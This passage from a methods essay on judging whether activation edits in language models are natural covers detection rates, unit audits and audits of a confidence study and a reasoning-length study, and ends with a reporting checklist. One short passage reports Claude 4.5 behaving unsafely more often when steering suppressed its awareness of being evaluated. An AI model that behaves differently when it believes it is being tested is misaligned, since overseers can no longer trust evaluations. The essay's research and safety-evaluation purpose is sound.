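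A direction found by optimisation needs controls found by the same optimisation, for example with shuffled labels, because it will nearly always beat directions that were not optimised.

For a claim about **ordinary use**, the 5% false-alarm rate, the 95% detection rate and the 99% range are all conventions. The requirement to catch 59 planted departures with no misses follows from the 95% detection rate. The researcher has to justify the margin by showing what later layers do with the state. Even with these rates, passing the check lowers a 90% probability of a departure only to 32%, so the detector isn't enough to establish this claim on its own.

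For the unit audit, a reasonable convention is to require that at least 90% of the effect remains, and the answer stays the same, when the researcher limits later units to their natural ranges. This is stricter than Liu and Chen's cut-off of one typical natural margin. Suppose an edited run favours "she" by half a typical margin, and limiting the units makes it favour "he" by a tenth of one. The unusual activity decided the answer, but the shift is only 0.6 of a typical margin, so the change falls below their cut-off.

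A researcher can also check an edit against a natural prompt. If an edit to "The king from Paris said that" is supposed to make the subject female, the researcher can run "The queen from Paris said that" and compare the output, the active units and the attention weights. These needn't match exactly, since the new prompt also changes the state at other positions, but in the example with $a$ and $b$ the comparison exposes three of the four edits. If no prompt produces the edited value, the researcher can still say that the network responds to it, but not that the network ordinarily uses it.

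**Completeness and safety.** A detector scores only the states that a researcher's edits produced, but a claim that nothing else matters also covers components nobody edited and contexts nobody tried. Current tests nearly always miss pathways that appear only in unusual combinations of neurons.

Rare failures also matter for safety. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million independent trials with no failures. The trials also have to resemble real use, which is hard to guarantee when people are trying to cause the failure.

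Steering results are easy to misread in this setting. Mishra and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude 4.5. The model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but it behaved unsafely more often when Anthropic used steering to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, with a misalignment rate of 8% in one trial. The increase is a good reason to distrust the standard tests, but 8% isn't an estimate of how often the unsteered model would misbehave in use.

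Mishra and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could produce the same behaviour, because no prompt produces the steered states. They are right, but their result doesn't show that prompts can't produce the behaviour either. Different hidden states can lead to the same harmful answer, so a prompt might produce that answer without reproducing the steered state.

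### Audit of the verbal-confidence study

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* argues that Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence as it finishes an answer, stores it at the newline that follows, and retrieves it when prompted for it. The paper reports that its interventions stayed within the natural distribution, although the cosines for strength-5 steering fell outside their natural band.

The gap looks tiny because cosines near 1 are compressed. Converting them to angles makes it clearer:

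| Position | Steering at strength 2 | Steering at strength 5 | Edge of the natural band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newline after the answer | 2.6°, 2.6° | 7.3°, 6.3° | 3.6° |
| Next token (control) | 2.6°, 3.6° | 6.8°, 5.7° | 4.4° |

At the newline, the strength-5 angles are about twice the limit. The change is also large when measured by distance. For a state of length 100, strength 5 adds a vector of length 15, while two natural states that differ by the limiting angle and by 10% in length are only 12 apart.

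The strength-2 edits pass this check, but passing means little. The natural band comes from comparing different trials, while the edited figures come from comparing a state with its own original. Any small enough edit therefore passes, even in a direction in which natural states never vary. Mean ablation also passes.

The patching figures compare the clean state with the corrupted state it replaced. The patched state is an exact copy of the clean one, so only its combination with a context where averages have replaced the answer tokens might be unnatural. The paper's table doesn't measure that combination. The paper also says the result holds for all four interventions, but the table omits one of them, the swaps between trials.

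The control at the next token is much better evidence than the distribution check, because edits there moved the state about as far without affecting confidence. In the patching experiment, the cosine before patching was 0.999 at both positions, but restoring the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered −1.4%. This counts against general disruption, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that operates only when later tokens attend to the newline. Steering the newline in other directions, matched in length and covariance, would help rule that out.

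The swap experiment already has something close to such a control. After matching question and answer lengths, the researchers copied newline states between trials with high and low confidence, and also between trials with similar confidence. Both kinds of swap put a state from another trial into the context, but swaps between high and low confidence changed the stated confidence more than swaps between trials with similar confidence did.

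By the proposed standard, the study gives strong evidence that the newline carries confidence information. It also gives real evidence that the model ordinarily uses the newline. With a short prompt, blocking the final token's attention to the newline changed the answer in about 21% of trials, compared with about 10% for a control. The paper does not report a detection rate, a unit audit or a check of whether each edited state fits its context. The conclusion may well be right, but the published distribution check adds little support for it.

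### Audit of the halt-vector study

In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) studied a direction that controls how long a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model thinks before it answers. They found it by comparing average layer-18 states before and after the model's answer had settled. To make the effect of steering permanent, they fine-tuned the layers up to 18 and left the later ones fixed. Some versions learned to increase the state's projection onto the direction, and others learned to reproduce the whole steered state.

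They split each state into its part along the unit direction $\hat u$ and the rest, and compared the rest with the original model's state at the same token:

$$h_\perp = h - (h \cdot \hat u)\,\hat u, \qquad \text{drift} = \lVert h_\perp - h_{\perp,\text{base}} \rVert$$

They then counted the share of tokens whose drift was outside the original model's 99th-percentile band. Here are four versions, with results on the 24 training problems:

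| Version | Tokens outside the band | Change in thinking length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Whole steered state | 0.0% | −25% | 0.79 |
| Projection, target 30 | 0.4% | +38% | 0.57 |
| Projection, target 50 | 4.0% | +43% | 0.57 |

This improves on cosine and norm in three ways. It separates the intended change from side effects, so a strong edit doesn't fail just for being strong. It counts individual tokens, which an average could hide. It also has a baseline, since 1% of the original model's states fall outside the band.

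The 1% baseline is misleading for this purpose. The band measures how much the original model's states vary, while drift compares two versions of the same state. An adapter that does nothing has a drift of zero, so its share is 0%, not 1%. Jayabahu and Adeleke conclude that only the version at 4.0% is clearly above the baseline. But the version at 0.4% lost just as much accuracy, so a rule that accepted anything below 1% would have passed a badly damaged model.

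The amount of drift was more informative than the band. Versions with more drift tended to have lower accuracy (rank correlation −0.80). Jayabahu and Adeleke therefore call their result "comparative, not categorical", which is fair. But drift is a single length, so it can miss a small shift in a direction where natural states barely vary. They also measured it on fixed text, so the figures don't cover the states a damaged model reaches while generating its own text.

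The study also includes two useful direction controls. Repeating the training with a random direction of the same magnitude lengthened the model's reasoning by 10%, while using a direction that earlier work had linked to confidence shortened it by 4%. Two controls aren't many, but the second is demanding because it also comes from a difference of means. The study therefore supports the claim that its original direction can shorten the model's reasoning. Showing that the model ordinarily uses that direction to determine when to stop would need the further checks in the table.

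### A reporting checklist

Lin and Liu want papers to say whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, give a test or possible refutation for each, and explain what changes if an assumption fails. None of the ten papers they read had a section on these assumptions. They found the same for 30 papers, but those coders saw only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't check the main text. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. Asking for specific numbers should make boilerplate harder to write.

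For a claim that depends on edited states being natural, a paper should report:

- **Claim:** which of the four kinds it is, and what result would have led the researchers to drop it.
- **Edit:** the layer, positions and strength, with the strength in natural standard deviations along the edited direction.
- **Reference set:** the texts, the number of distinct prompts, and which parts of the context it holds fixed.
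- **Detector:** the score, the threshold and the false-alarm rate on held-out prompts.
- **Detection rate:** the number caught and missed for each kind and size of planted departure.
- **Results:** the share of edited states flagged at each strength and layer, including the strengths that failed.
- **Controls:** the directions and positions tested, how the researchers matched them, and their effects.
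- **Later layers:** the newly active units and changed attention weights, and how much of the effect remains after resetting them.
- **Natural comparison:** the prompts that produce the same value without an edit, and how their results differ.
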